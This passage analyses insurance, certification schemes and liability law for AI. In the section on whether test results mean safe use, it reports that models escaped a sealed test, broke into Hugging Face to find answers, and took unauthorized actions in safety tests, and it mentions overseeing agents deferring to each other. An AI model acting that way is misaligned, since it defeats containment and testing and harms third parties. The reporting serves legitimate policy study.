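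Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication, but doubt that insurers can tell whether customers use it properly or which precautions matter most. Neither Riedenstein nor Trout gives figures that would settle this. A good study would compare companies whose insurers began to require multi-factor authentication with similar companies whose insurers did not, and count both the accounts it protected and the later break-ins. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the insurers' influence from that of software vendors, regulators and companies' own fear of attack.

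Trout's figures suggest that insurers can price cyber risk. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims, less than in earlier years. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* argues instead that insurers have consistently mispriced premiums because they know little about what causes serious incidents.

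Even if Trout is right about pricing, insurers' profits don't show that their customers were secure. An insurer can make money while break-ins increase if it raises premiums fast enough. Trout's stronger argument is that even crude prices can limit risk. A company whose premium rises with its size and the danger of its industry has a reason to expand risky activities more slowly, even if its insurer doesn't reward it for being careful.

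In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen gives insurers more credit than Schwarcz and Wolff do. He writes that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist in the 2010s. But he also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers claimed. Both can be true, because a questionnaire can influence what thousands of companies buy and write into their policies even if nobody checks whether the precautions work. "Determined" is probably too strong, because companies also had to satisfy customers and regulators.

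### Failed, displaced or never tried?

Nobody has fully tried UL's model on software security. In its early decades, UL combined insurers' money, laboratory testing and outside pressure to buy certified products, and none of these attempts had all three. CITL tested software, but insurers did not make its scores a condition of cover. Cyber Catalyst involved insurers, but its reviews were not thorough and its rewards were uncertain. The Cyber Trust Mark has government backing and may eventually include regular retests, but its founders designed it for shoppers, and no product has it yet.

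Questionnaires also partly displaced the Underwriters Laboratories model. They gave underwriters a cheap way to sort customers, and they covered passwords, backups and staff procedures, which a product label would miss. Insurers competing for business can also get customers to accept a form that takes an afternoon much more easily than an inspection by engineers.

Insurers had more than two decades to pay for a laboratory and did not, partly for financial reasons, so the idea probably needs more than a fair chance. In 2017 they were keeping about two-thirds of premiums before expenses, so they had little immediate need to reduce break-ins. When losses rose, they could raise prices at the next renewal. They also had no cartel like the fire insurers' to keep customers from escaping a surcharge.

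The technical objections would have remained even with enough money. A software laboratory would have needed to retest products after major updates, withdraw ratings quickly when someone found a serious flaw, and check how customers had set the products up. In 1999, Tan proposed versions of the retesting and the setup checks, borrowing from UL's rules for safes and alarm installers. All this work would have made the laboratory much more expensive than one that tested a wall switch and then visited the factory. Insurers have never paid for even a small trial that could show whether the savings in claims would cover the cost.

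## AI certification and AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the makers of some AI products could have them certified, but insurers still had no joint laboratory for testing AI. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in July 2025. UL Solutions published criteria for products containing AI that October. In June 2026, a consortium that includes Armilla, AIUC's competitor, began writing criteria for other certifiers to use.

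Companies can ignore all three without breaking any law. Large insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. If they use that permission widely, many companies will need separate AI coverage, and the insurers that sell it could insist on a certificate. In Connecticut, a pilot program will let companies use a certificate as evidence in some lawsuits from October 2027.

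### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 covers six areas and applies to AI agents, such as a program that answers a store's customers and issues refunds. The examples below draw on the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, and on Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep the agent from leaking customers' data |
| Security | Resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message |
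| Safety | Have outsiders test the agent, and have people review harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Test for invented answers and for actions the agent has no permission to take |
| Accountability | Make a plan for failures and check suppliers |
| Society | Set up guardrails against use in cyberattacks |

AIUC-1's requirements vary in strictness. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarizes two requirements in the society category as duties to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. That wording probably lets an agent's maker meet them by citing protections that its model supplier built. This is sensible for a small company that uses someone else's model, but it makes the certificate weak evidence about catastrophic risks.

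Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorized to certify agents. As Schellman describes the process, AIUC first helps the company fix any shortcomings, including those in its policies and technical controls. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to see whether it leaks data, makes things up or misuses its tools. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, which has provisional approval as an auditor, says that auditors must examine the code, settings and logs of the working product, and that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. BSI advertises a similar combination of audit and attack in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

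The whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the company has the agent tested again at least every three months. AIUC also reviews the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

Quarterly tests partly address Schneier's objection that a security rating can go out of date within weeks. They are far more frequent than the three-year or five-year renewals under discussion for the Cyber Trust Mark. But a company could still switch its agent to a different model the day after a test, and customers might then rely on an untested version for almost three months.

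Fieldguide, whose agents do work for audit and advisory firms, is one certificate holder. Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate in May, along with praise from Schellman's chief executive for the rigor of the testing. That praise is weak evidence because Schellman earns money from AI audits. Comparing losses from certified agents with losses from similar uncertified ones would be better evidence, but the standard is probably too new for that. An underwriter would also want to know how many attacks can succeed against an agent that still passes.

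### AIUC's several roles

AIUC owns the standard, helps applicants meet it, runs the technical tests and sells insurance to companies that pass. The older UL avoided advising its applicants. Schellman offers some protection because it only assesses companies and does not advise them. But its verdict depends partly on AIUC's tests of agents that AIUC had helped to improve.

AIUC requires certification before it will provide insurance, which it arranges through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argue that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game." If AIUC passes an unreliable agent, the resulting claims should hurt its business, which should give it a reason to test honestly.

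How much they would hurt AIUC depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer issues. Because a commission grows with sales, it gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents, unless it also depends on claims. AIUC would eventually suffer if its partner lost money and left, but the fire insurers behind UL had a more direct reason to be strict because they paid for fire damage themselves. Mindgard also reports criticism of AIUC for being both certifier and insurer. Mindgard sells AI security tests and may gain from doubts about AIUC, but the objection is reasonable.

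### UL's criteria for AI products

UL 3115 covers products that contain AI. The launch notice, which I-Connect007 carries in full, describes UL 3115 as an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria that UL Solutions writes for new technologies that have no UL standard yet. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL Mark. UL Solutions says its assessments examine nine qualities, including robustness, security, privacy and fairness.

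UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. One went to Qcells for an agent that forecasts a data center's power supply and demand and coordinates its energy equipment, while people remain in control. The other went to Omniconn for a system that runs heating, cooling and other equipment in buildings. An AI failure in either system could affect physical equipment, so certifying them is close to UL's traditional work.

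In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, says it provides the service "entirely through document review," with no physical testing. Customers send in documents that show how they built the system. In the same interview, Slone also says that UL Solutions tests how a system responds under different conditions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second describes tests that customers run and write up. The first is more specific and less flattering to the company, so it is probably the more accurate account of what UL Solutions did in the first half of 2026.

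A careful reading of a company's documents should reveal if nobody has the job of supervising an agent or if there is no procedure for updates. But documents can't establish that the agent behaves as its maker describes. UL's early engineers, by contrast, tested the switches themselves.

Slone says a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, and that UL Solutions does not declare AI safe in general. The company plans to monitor certified products and recertify them as they change. It can revise UL 3115 quickly because the document is not yet a full standard.

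UL 3115 does not continue the precedent UL set for certification by insurers. Insurers no longer run UL Solutions. A nonprofit controls the company, and manufacturers pay for its assessments. No insurer has to accept the certificate or charge less because of it. UL Solutions also sells advice on using AI responsibly, which makes it more like a consulting firm.

### The consortium that Armilla joined

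The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on June 17. It named 13 members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Siemens and Armilla. Appia writes specifications, and others assess products against them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's purpose as turning international standards and other frameworks into practical criteria.

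As Dawson of Armilla explains, Appia's work covers both what a company must do and how an assessor should check it. For example, a standard might require a person to oversee an agent that approves loans. An assessor then needs to know what counts as evidence of oversight, such as records of how often staff reversed the agent's decisions. Without that guidance, two assessors could examine the same agent and disagree about whether it passes.

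Dawson argues that an underwriter needs to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and promises an undeserved $200 refund in one of every 10,000. The expected cost of those refunds is $20,000 a year. If the chatbot also has a one-in-ten chance each year of making a $5 million error, the expected cost of that error is $500,000 a year, 25 times as much. A benchmark of ordinary accuracy would mostly measure the refund errors, and a certificate showing that the company has an AI policy would not show how likely either kind of error is.

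Appia's specifications may eventually help with this, but insurers have little control over the work, far less than they had over the early UL. Armilla was the first member from the insurance industry, and several members build or sell the AI systems that assessors would examine. Dawson values this mix because evidence has to satisfy customers and regulators as well as insurers.

Insurers jointly fund IIHS but do not appear to jointly fund any AI testing body. Trout and colleagues were still calling for a jointly funded one in July 2026.

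| Scheme | Founder | Who pays | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Companies that want a certificate | Companies that want AIUC's insurance or whose customers demand the certificate |
| UL 3115 | UL Solutions | Makers of AI products | Makers whose customers demand it |
| Appia | The Linux Foundation and member companies | Presumably the members | Nobody yet |

### Insurers ask to exclude AI

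Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so people in the industry generally assume that these policies cover harm caused by AI. If a store's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, the store's liability insurer would probably pay. If the policy excluded AI, the store might have to pay the claim itself.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. In April, The Information reported that state commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and reports that some exclusions took effect as early as January. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

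The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a private body, writes standard clauses that many insurers can add to their policies. PYMNTS describes two optional AI exclusions from ISO, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that interest in three was growing. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told the magazine that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure."

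These figures show what insurers are allowed to do, not how many customers have lost cover. The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies, and an insurer with approval can still leave the exclusion out. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, forecasts that exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals, which is plausible given the number of filings.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Allen cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which applied nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright because insurers cannot put a ceiling on the largest possible loss, do not know how often losses will happen and cannot see how customers use the technology. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States also grew by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to data from Testudo, another seller of AI insurance.

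Some insurers are offering AI cover instead. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's AI governance before agreeing to insure that customer. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgages and insures the tool's performance. This comes closest to the incentive behind the old fire laboratories, because Munich Re loses money if its evaluation was wrong. But the evaluation doesn't produce a public mark that other insurers and buyers could use.

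These specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could be enough for a store with a chatbot, but it would cover only a small part of a leading AI developer's potential losses. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, 30 times the largest of those limits, and is paying it from its own funds. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. A certificate tied to a specialist policy therefore puts much less pressure on the largest developers than on the businesses that use their models.

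Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told investors in October that casualty underwriters had not yet taken AI liability into account (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He expected the industry to clarify its policies and exclude some AI losses while selling separate cover for them. He also thought that certification standards for the use of AI could emerge and help underwriters tell customers apart.

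Chubb is interested in certification even though it is one of the large insurers that sought exclusions from ordinary cover. Hemenway does not report that Chubb offered to pay for the standards or to lower premiums for certified customers. The fire insurers had paid for standards before UL's label existed.

### Contracts, policies and courts

Customers could make certification necessary without any new law. For example, a bank buying an AI customer service agent could require AIUC-1 certification in its contract, as the mill mutuals' clause of 1899 required electricians to use approved fittings. The software company would then need the certificate even if no insurer had asked for it.

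Sellers of certification emphasize this route most. Fin's guide recommends the certificate as a sign of trust for business customers, security reviewers, boards, regulators and purchasing departments, but does not list insurers. Sensiba counts more than 250 corporate security leaders in the consortium behind AIUC-1, up from the 60 or so in Schellman's earlier announcement. These leaders could write the requirement into contracts, though joining a consortium is much easier than refusing to buy from an uncertified supplier.

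The bank might ask for proof of insurance instead. Allen notes that businesses routinely turn away suppliers that cannot provide it. If the software company's ordinary policy excluded AI, the company would need specialist cover, and AIUC would require a certificate before selling that cover. Exclusions by large insurers could therefore increase demand for a small insurer's standard.

That chain breaks if the bank does not ask, if the ordinary policy still covers AI, or if another insurer will accept a questionnaire. Cyber insurers mostly accepted questionnaires, and Beazley's governance questions suggest that AI insurers may do the same. AIUC can enforce its standard only on its own customers.

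The software company might also want a certificate so that, if someone sues, it could argue that an independent certifier had found its precautions adequate. Courts often let companies present evidence that they followed an industry standard, but a jury can decide that the standard was too low. How much a certificate helps would depend on the court, the kind of claim and what the certifier had checked.

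### Connecticut's pilot

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The governor signed it on June 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The pilot starts on October 1, 2027 and ends on March 31, 2031, so the state had not approved any verifiers under it by December 2026.

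The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five organizations. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent and propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and a target. It must also explain how it will monitor models after they pass and how it will avoid conflicts of interest.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says that the state sets safety goals and the verifiers work out the technical criteria. The law names broad kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and loss of privacy, but applicants propose how much risk is acceptable. The department must then judge whether they have set the limit in the right place. It has to do this "within available appropriations," so the law does not guarantee extra money for experts.

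AI companies can choose whether to take part. Verifiers must have a procedure for reassessing a verified model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the company makes a material change to the model's training data, setting or intended use. The state can remove a verifier if its methods are misleading, or if a serious flaw in them results in a verified model causing the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent. The law does not make the verifier pay for the harm. It also leaves open who pays the verifier, an arrangement Weil objects to.

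A verified company gets a narrower benefit than full protection from legal liability. Suppose a verified model controls the heating in apartment buildings and turns it off in January. The pipes burst, and a tenant sues over ruined furniture.

| Situation | Can the company use its verification as evidence? |
|---|---|
| The approved program covered this kind of property damage | Yes, but the tenant can still win |
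| The approved program covered only injuries | No |
| The state attorney general brings an enforcement case | No |
| The company misled the verifier or acted recklessly | No |
| The company ignored a correction that the verifier required | No |

The law allows this evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. A verifier may also check a model for privacy risks, but a company that leaks personal data could not use the result in its defense if it were sued only for the loss of privacy. Many disputes over AI concern copyright or financial losses, which the pilot does not cover either.

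It is therefore uncertain how many companies will volunteer. Even in the injury and property cases, a court might have admitted the verification without the new law. Companies may care more about showing customers the name of a state-approved verifier. Insurers could also ask for verification, but section 47 gives them no role in the program.

The legislature revised the pilot before it began. An earlier version, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), would have run from July 2027 to June 2030. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the replacement "substantially similar." One difference is that the earlier version required the department to sign an agreement with each verifier, while the final law places the main duties directly on verifiers.

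By delaying the pilot's start, the revision also cut the time before its evaluation is due from 18 months to 15. The department must still evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, and it will spend part of those 15 months approving verifiers. The evaluators will be able to report how many companies joined and whether the verifiers did their work, but there will probably be too few injuries or lawsuits to tell whether verified models are safer.

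### Other states and Congress

Virginia has so far only asked a state commission to study IVOs, under a law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026, according to Fathom. California considered a stronger incentive than Connecticut's. Under SB 813, as Weil describes it, developers could have gained protection from some lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private organization that the attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

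The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal officials. These developers could then no longer avoid an audit by staying out of a voluntary program or choosing a less demanding insurer. The bill does not tie the audits to insurance, and Weil wants Congress to amend it to do so.

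## Which conditions behind UL and IIHS hold for AI

Insurers funded and governed IIHS, and they did the same for UL in its early years. No group of insurers has yet done this for AI.

| | UL | IIHS | Software security | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Fire insurers, then manufacturers | Auto insurers | Government for one laboratory, companies for a federal label | Companies that want certificates, and consortium members |
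| Object tested | Samples of equipment, then factory output | New cars | Programs, security products and connected devices | AI agents, or documents about AI products |
| Source of loss data | Insurers' reports on fires | Pooled claims and federal crash records | Incomplete claims and breach reports | Scattered claims, lawsuits and incident reports |
| What made the verdict bind | City inspectors, surcharges and contracts | Competition for car buyers | Nothing comparable | One insurer's condition of cover, and some customers' demands |
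| Years from founding to broad effect | About 30 | 53, or 17 from the first crash ratings | Not reached 27 years after the first proposal | Not reached 17 months after AIUC-1 began |

At UL's pace, an AI certification body founded in 2025 would have a broad effect in the 2050s. AI insurers might move faster, but only if they have the advantages that helped UL and IIHS.

### Insurers already carry AI losses

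Fire insurers were already paying for electrical fires when they backed Merrill's laboratory, so safer equipment would save them money at once. Insurers are in a similar position with AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of what insurers might have to pay because of AI agents was under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. This figure leaves out any harm from AI that insurers would not have to pay for.

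In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies already pay some claims. Gregory Allen replies in the CSIS paper that his proposals would help the market Abraham and Sharkey expect arrive sooner.

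The condition may not hold for long, though. In July 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy clauses, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

Insurers also have less influence over AI products than fire insurers had over switches. A switch maker that failed UL's test could redesign the switch, but much of the AI risk in today's policies belongs to businesses that use AI, and three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A store's insurer can require an employee to approve large refunds, but it can't make OpenAI retrain a model.

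The store can't easily pass its losses back to the supplier either. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A store that paid $60,000 in fees and lost $3 million could recover at most 2% of its loss.

### What exclusions would do to a joint laboratory

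Suppose the insurers' hypothetical jointly funded laboratory now tests AI. It still costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million in losses, and its eight equal members still have 80% of the market. How much insurers gain or lose depends on how much of the $100 million their policies would have paid.

| Share of prevented losses that policies cover | Group's saving | Group's net result | Each member's net result |
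|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | gain of $60 million | gain of $7.5 million |
| 50% | $40 million | gain of $20 million | gain of $2.5 million |
| 25% | $20 million | zero | zero |
| None | nothing | loss of $20 million | loss of $2.5 million |

In the last row the laboratory still prevents $100 million in losses, but all the benefit goes to the businesses and people who would have borne them. Insurers save nothing because they would not have paid claims on those losses. Even partial exclusions make the laboratory harder to fund. With half the losses excluded, a group needs a 40% market share to break even, up from 20%.

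Software updates could also raise the laboratory's cost by requiring frequent retesting. At four times the cost, the group would break even only if every loss were covered.

Insurers could still pay for the laboratory as an investment in future business. Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared infrastructure. If insurers earn five cents on each dollar of premium, as in the earlier example, the group would need $400 million a year in new premiums to recover its $20 million. That may be worthwhile in a fast-growing market, but it is a weaker motive than existing claims. A competitor outside the group could also sell to the same customers without helping to fund the laboratory.

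Insurers can coordinate on AI, since many have filed to use the same ISO exclusions. But adopting a standard clause costs little. Fire insurers had collective rates to discourage undercutting, and HLDI's members get claims data that outsiders don't. AI insurers could copy HLDI by sharing pooled incident data only with companies that help pay for testing.

A more basic reason for doubt is Avraham and Porat's argument that insurers need risk to stay in business. *The Dark Side of Insurance* applies this argument to insurers as a group, which implies that they should not want a joint laboratory. UL and IIHS count against the strongest version of the argument, because insurers paid for both.

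### Few claims, and very different ones

HLDI works because many owners drive the same model of car and file similar claims. AI losses are fewer and much more varied. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, tracked 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024. HLDI can divide claims by years of cover to get a claim rate, but an incident count alone doesn't include the systems that ran without trouble.

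Allen points out how much AI losses differ in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of the three would be useless, but a sensible insurer would price chatbot mistakes, fraud and copyright disputes separately. It could probably learn what refund errors cost long before it could estimate the cost of AI losses in general.

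Even good claims records go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold a year, so last year's claims came from agents that could do much less. The report suggests using current test results in place of some of the missing claims history, which is sensible if those results predict losses.

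More incident reporting would also give insurers data beyond their own customers' claims. Allen wants a federal standards agency to run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on the aviation system to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither measure would produce a record as complete as HLDI's.

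### Does a good test result mean safe use?

IIHS could compare its ratings with deaths on the road, but AI certificates are too new for a similar comparison.

AI systems can also undermine a test in ways a car can't. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. According to the CSIS paper, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A model that finds the answers may get a high score that doesn't measure the skill being tested. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

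Testing one agent can also miss problems that arise between agents. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam. Each correctly judged it fake, but they agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

UL could forbid a switch maker to change its product without consultation, but AI developers change theirs constantly. Weil would have insurers cover the developer rather than a particular model. A policy would last a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk when the developer made a major change, such as training a new frontier model (one of the most capable available) or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. Insurers already do something similar in workers' compensation, where they adjust the premium once they know the employer's actual payroll. Reassessment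 would work less well for a store that uses someone else's model, because the store may not know what its supplier has changed.

An agent can also become less safe without changing. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Quarterly tests can't keep up. Trout and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and model suppliers could eventually send insurers data on how customers use their agents. That would be the closest equivalent to UL's factory inspections, but it would depend on the suppliers' cooperation.

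### One model, thousands of policyholders

Insurance works only if customers' losses are mostly independent of each other. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI.

| | Businesses fail independently | All fail together, through one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Usual year | $4 million to $16 million | nothing |
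| Very bad year | more than $20 million, less than once in 500 years | $1 billion, once in 100 years |

Both columns have the same average, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve would almost certainly survive the first and would fail in the very bad year of the second, possibly after looking very profitable for decades.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats agents built on a shared model as close to the second column. It therefore recommends adding their potential losses together, without reducing the total for having many customers. This assumption is reasonable for an outage or a security hole in the model, but too pessimistic for some other failures, because two stores can give the same model different tools and permissions. One may let its agent issue refunds while the other has an employee approve them.

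Insurers can't spread the risk very far across suppliers, though. If three companies supply 80% of deployments, at least one must supply more than a quarter. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists possible causes of a shared failure, including an update that makes a model invent answers to certain questions, a security flaw, and a regulator ordering the model off the market. None of these requires an outside event like a hurricane, and there is no obvious scale for how severe such a failure might be.

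Fire insurers limited how much they risked on any one property because one fire could burn a whole district. AI insurers could likewise limit their exposure to each model, but they often don't know which models their customers use.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model suppliers. This may keep insurers solvent, but it conflicts with the report's call for them to fund an institute that studies such failures. Insurers save nothing by preventing losses their policies exclude, as in the last row of the laboratory example.

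### When harmed people cannot collect

A liability insurer pays only when the customer legally owes money. If an AI product causes $10 million of harm a year and the victims recover a tenth of it, the insurer pays $1 million. A precaution that costs $2 million a year and prevents all the harm would save society $8 million a year, but the insurer would lose $1 million a year by paying for it.

Fire insurers rarely had this problem, because the owner of a burned building could claim on their own policy without showing that anyone was at fault. People harmed by AI often have to prove fault. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that it is difficult to prove what went wrong and who was negligent, because AI systems are hard to inspect and several companies may have helped build one.

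Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American supplier's is unsettled. Rosanes describes how companies can also blame each other. A business may say its AI agent was badly made, and the developer may reply that the business set it up wrongly or gave it too much access.

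Contracts also leave some losses uncovered. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI providers often refuse responsibility for the indirect losses their products cause, so users go uncompensated. Hugging Face had no contract with the company whose models broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote.

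Trout would address this by making liability clearer and stricter, so that a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Insurers would then gain less from good lawyers and more from preventing accidents. But researchers comparing American states where people injured in car crashes claim from their own insurers with states where they sue the other driver have found no conclusive difference in accident rates. Liability may matter more for AI, because a few developers could harm millions of people who can't harm them in return, whereas almost any driver can cause a crash or be hurt in one.

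### A loss bigger than the policy

Trout and colleagues consider a hypothetical disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage. They think private insurers could pay for catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty.

Suppose an AI disaster causes $100 billion in damage, and the developer responsible has $2 billion of insurance and $30 billion of its own money (these figures are invented). The insurer pays $2 billion, the developer pays $30 billion and goes bankrupt, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $68 billion. The insurer would have paid the same $2 billion if the damage had been $20 billion. It therefore has good reason to prevent the disaster, but no financial reason to keep the damage at $20 billion rather than $100 billion.

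Weil accepts this limit and proposes several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. If any frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all of them would share the cost. After a near miss, courts could award extra damages based on the disaster that almost happened.

Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses to reduce the extreme risks. Stronger containment during testing, for example, would have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in and could also prevent something much worse. But the overlap is partial, since a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon would not reduce claims over refunds.

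Since 1975, American nuclear reactor operators have had to help pay if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. This gave each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Yet Trout notes that operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The accident apparently motivated them more than the possibility of having to help pay for one.

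Allen proposes preparing a federal backstop for losses that exceed private coverage. Under figures he takes from the Trout report, each developer would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses into the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. He concedes that nuclear power is a simpler case. There were roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Congress would have to define in advance which failures the backstop covers, or the courts could spend years deciding whether the government owes anything.

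### Do insurers regulate, or only limit the damage?

In an article for the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers have an advantage over government agencies because they can use prices. An agency has to decide whether everyone must take a precaution, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the precaution is worth its cost. Auto insurers, for example, often gave a 20% discount to owners who installed Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover.

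Ben-Shahar and Logue also think a manufacturer's liability insurer can do more to make products safer than a consumer's health insurer. The liability insurer examines the manufacturer's designs and quality controls, while the health insurer doesn't know which products its customers buy. This supports insuring AI developers as well as the businesses that use their models. The argument from discounts is weaker for AI, because insurers rarely know how much a given precaution reduces AI losses.

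Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in 2022, arguing that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance causes. A deductible, for instance, only returns to customers some of the risk that the policy took away. They doubt that insurers often prevent more harm than their coverage causes. Trout notes that one obstacle to prevention is that competitors soon take the savings. Abraham and Schwarcz agree, however, that specialized insurers can be quite effective.

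Crash testing is a better answer to Abraham and Schwarcz than discounts are. IIHS's ratings led carmakers to change cars that both insured and uninsured people drive, so they did more than offset careless driving by policyholders. But that success came from jointly funded research, which AI insurers have not yet paid for.

Trout, who works for AIUC, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes, which optimistic founders competing for customers are likely to neglect. The paper also compares two ways of requiring AI companies to buy insurance.

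Under the first, many companies would have to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Trout expects insurers to compete on price, do little research and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Under the second option, which Trout prefers, only a few frontier developers would need insurance. They would have to carry at least about $2 billion in coverage for specified catastrophes, and could not use captive insurers. With that much at stake, an insurer would have to act before the first claim.

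Finding an insurer is difficult. Trout estimates from conversations in the industry that a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Cover much above that amount would probably be unavailable. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

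Nuclear power is again the precedent. Plant owners have a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. INPO's findings affect their premiums. But the industry set up both bodies after the accident at Three Mile Island, whose operator already had liability insurance from a company that made serious efforts to monitor its customers. Insurance with inspections did not prevent that accident, though nobody can tell how many others it prevented.

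### Who should hire the verifier?

Weil's case against letting developers choose their own verifiers rests partly on the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose which agency would rate those securities, which put competing agencies under pressure to be lenient. A government could revoke the license of a lenient AI verifier, but it would need enough expertise to recognize one. Weil argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to leave the checking to private companies.

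Weil's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. The insurer that would pay for a mistake would check the developer's safety or hire an independent firm to do it. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay, but would not have to judge individual models.

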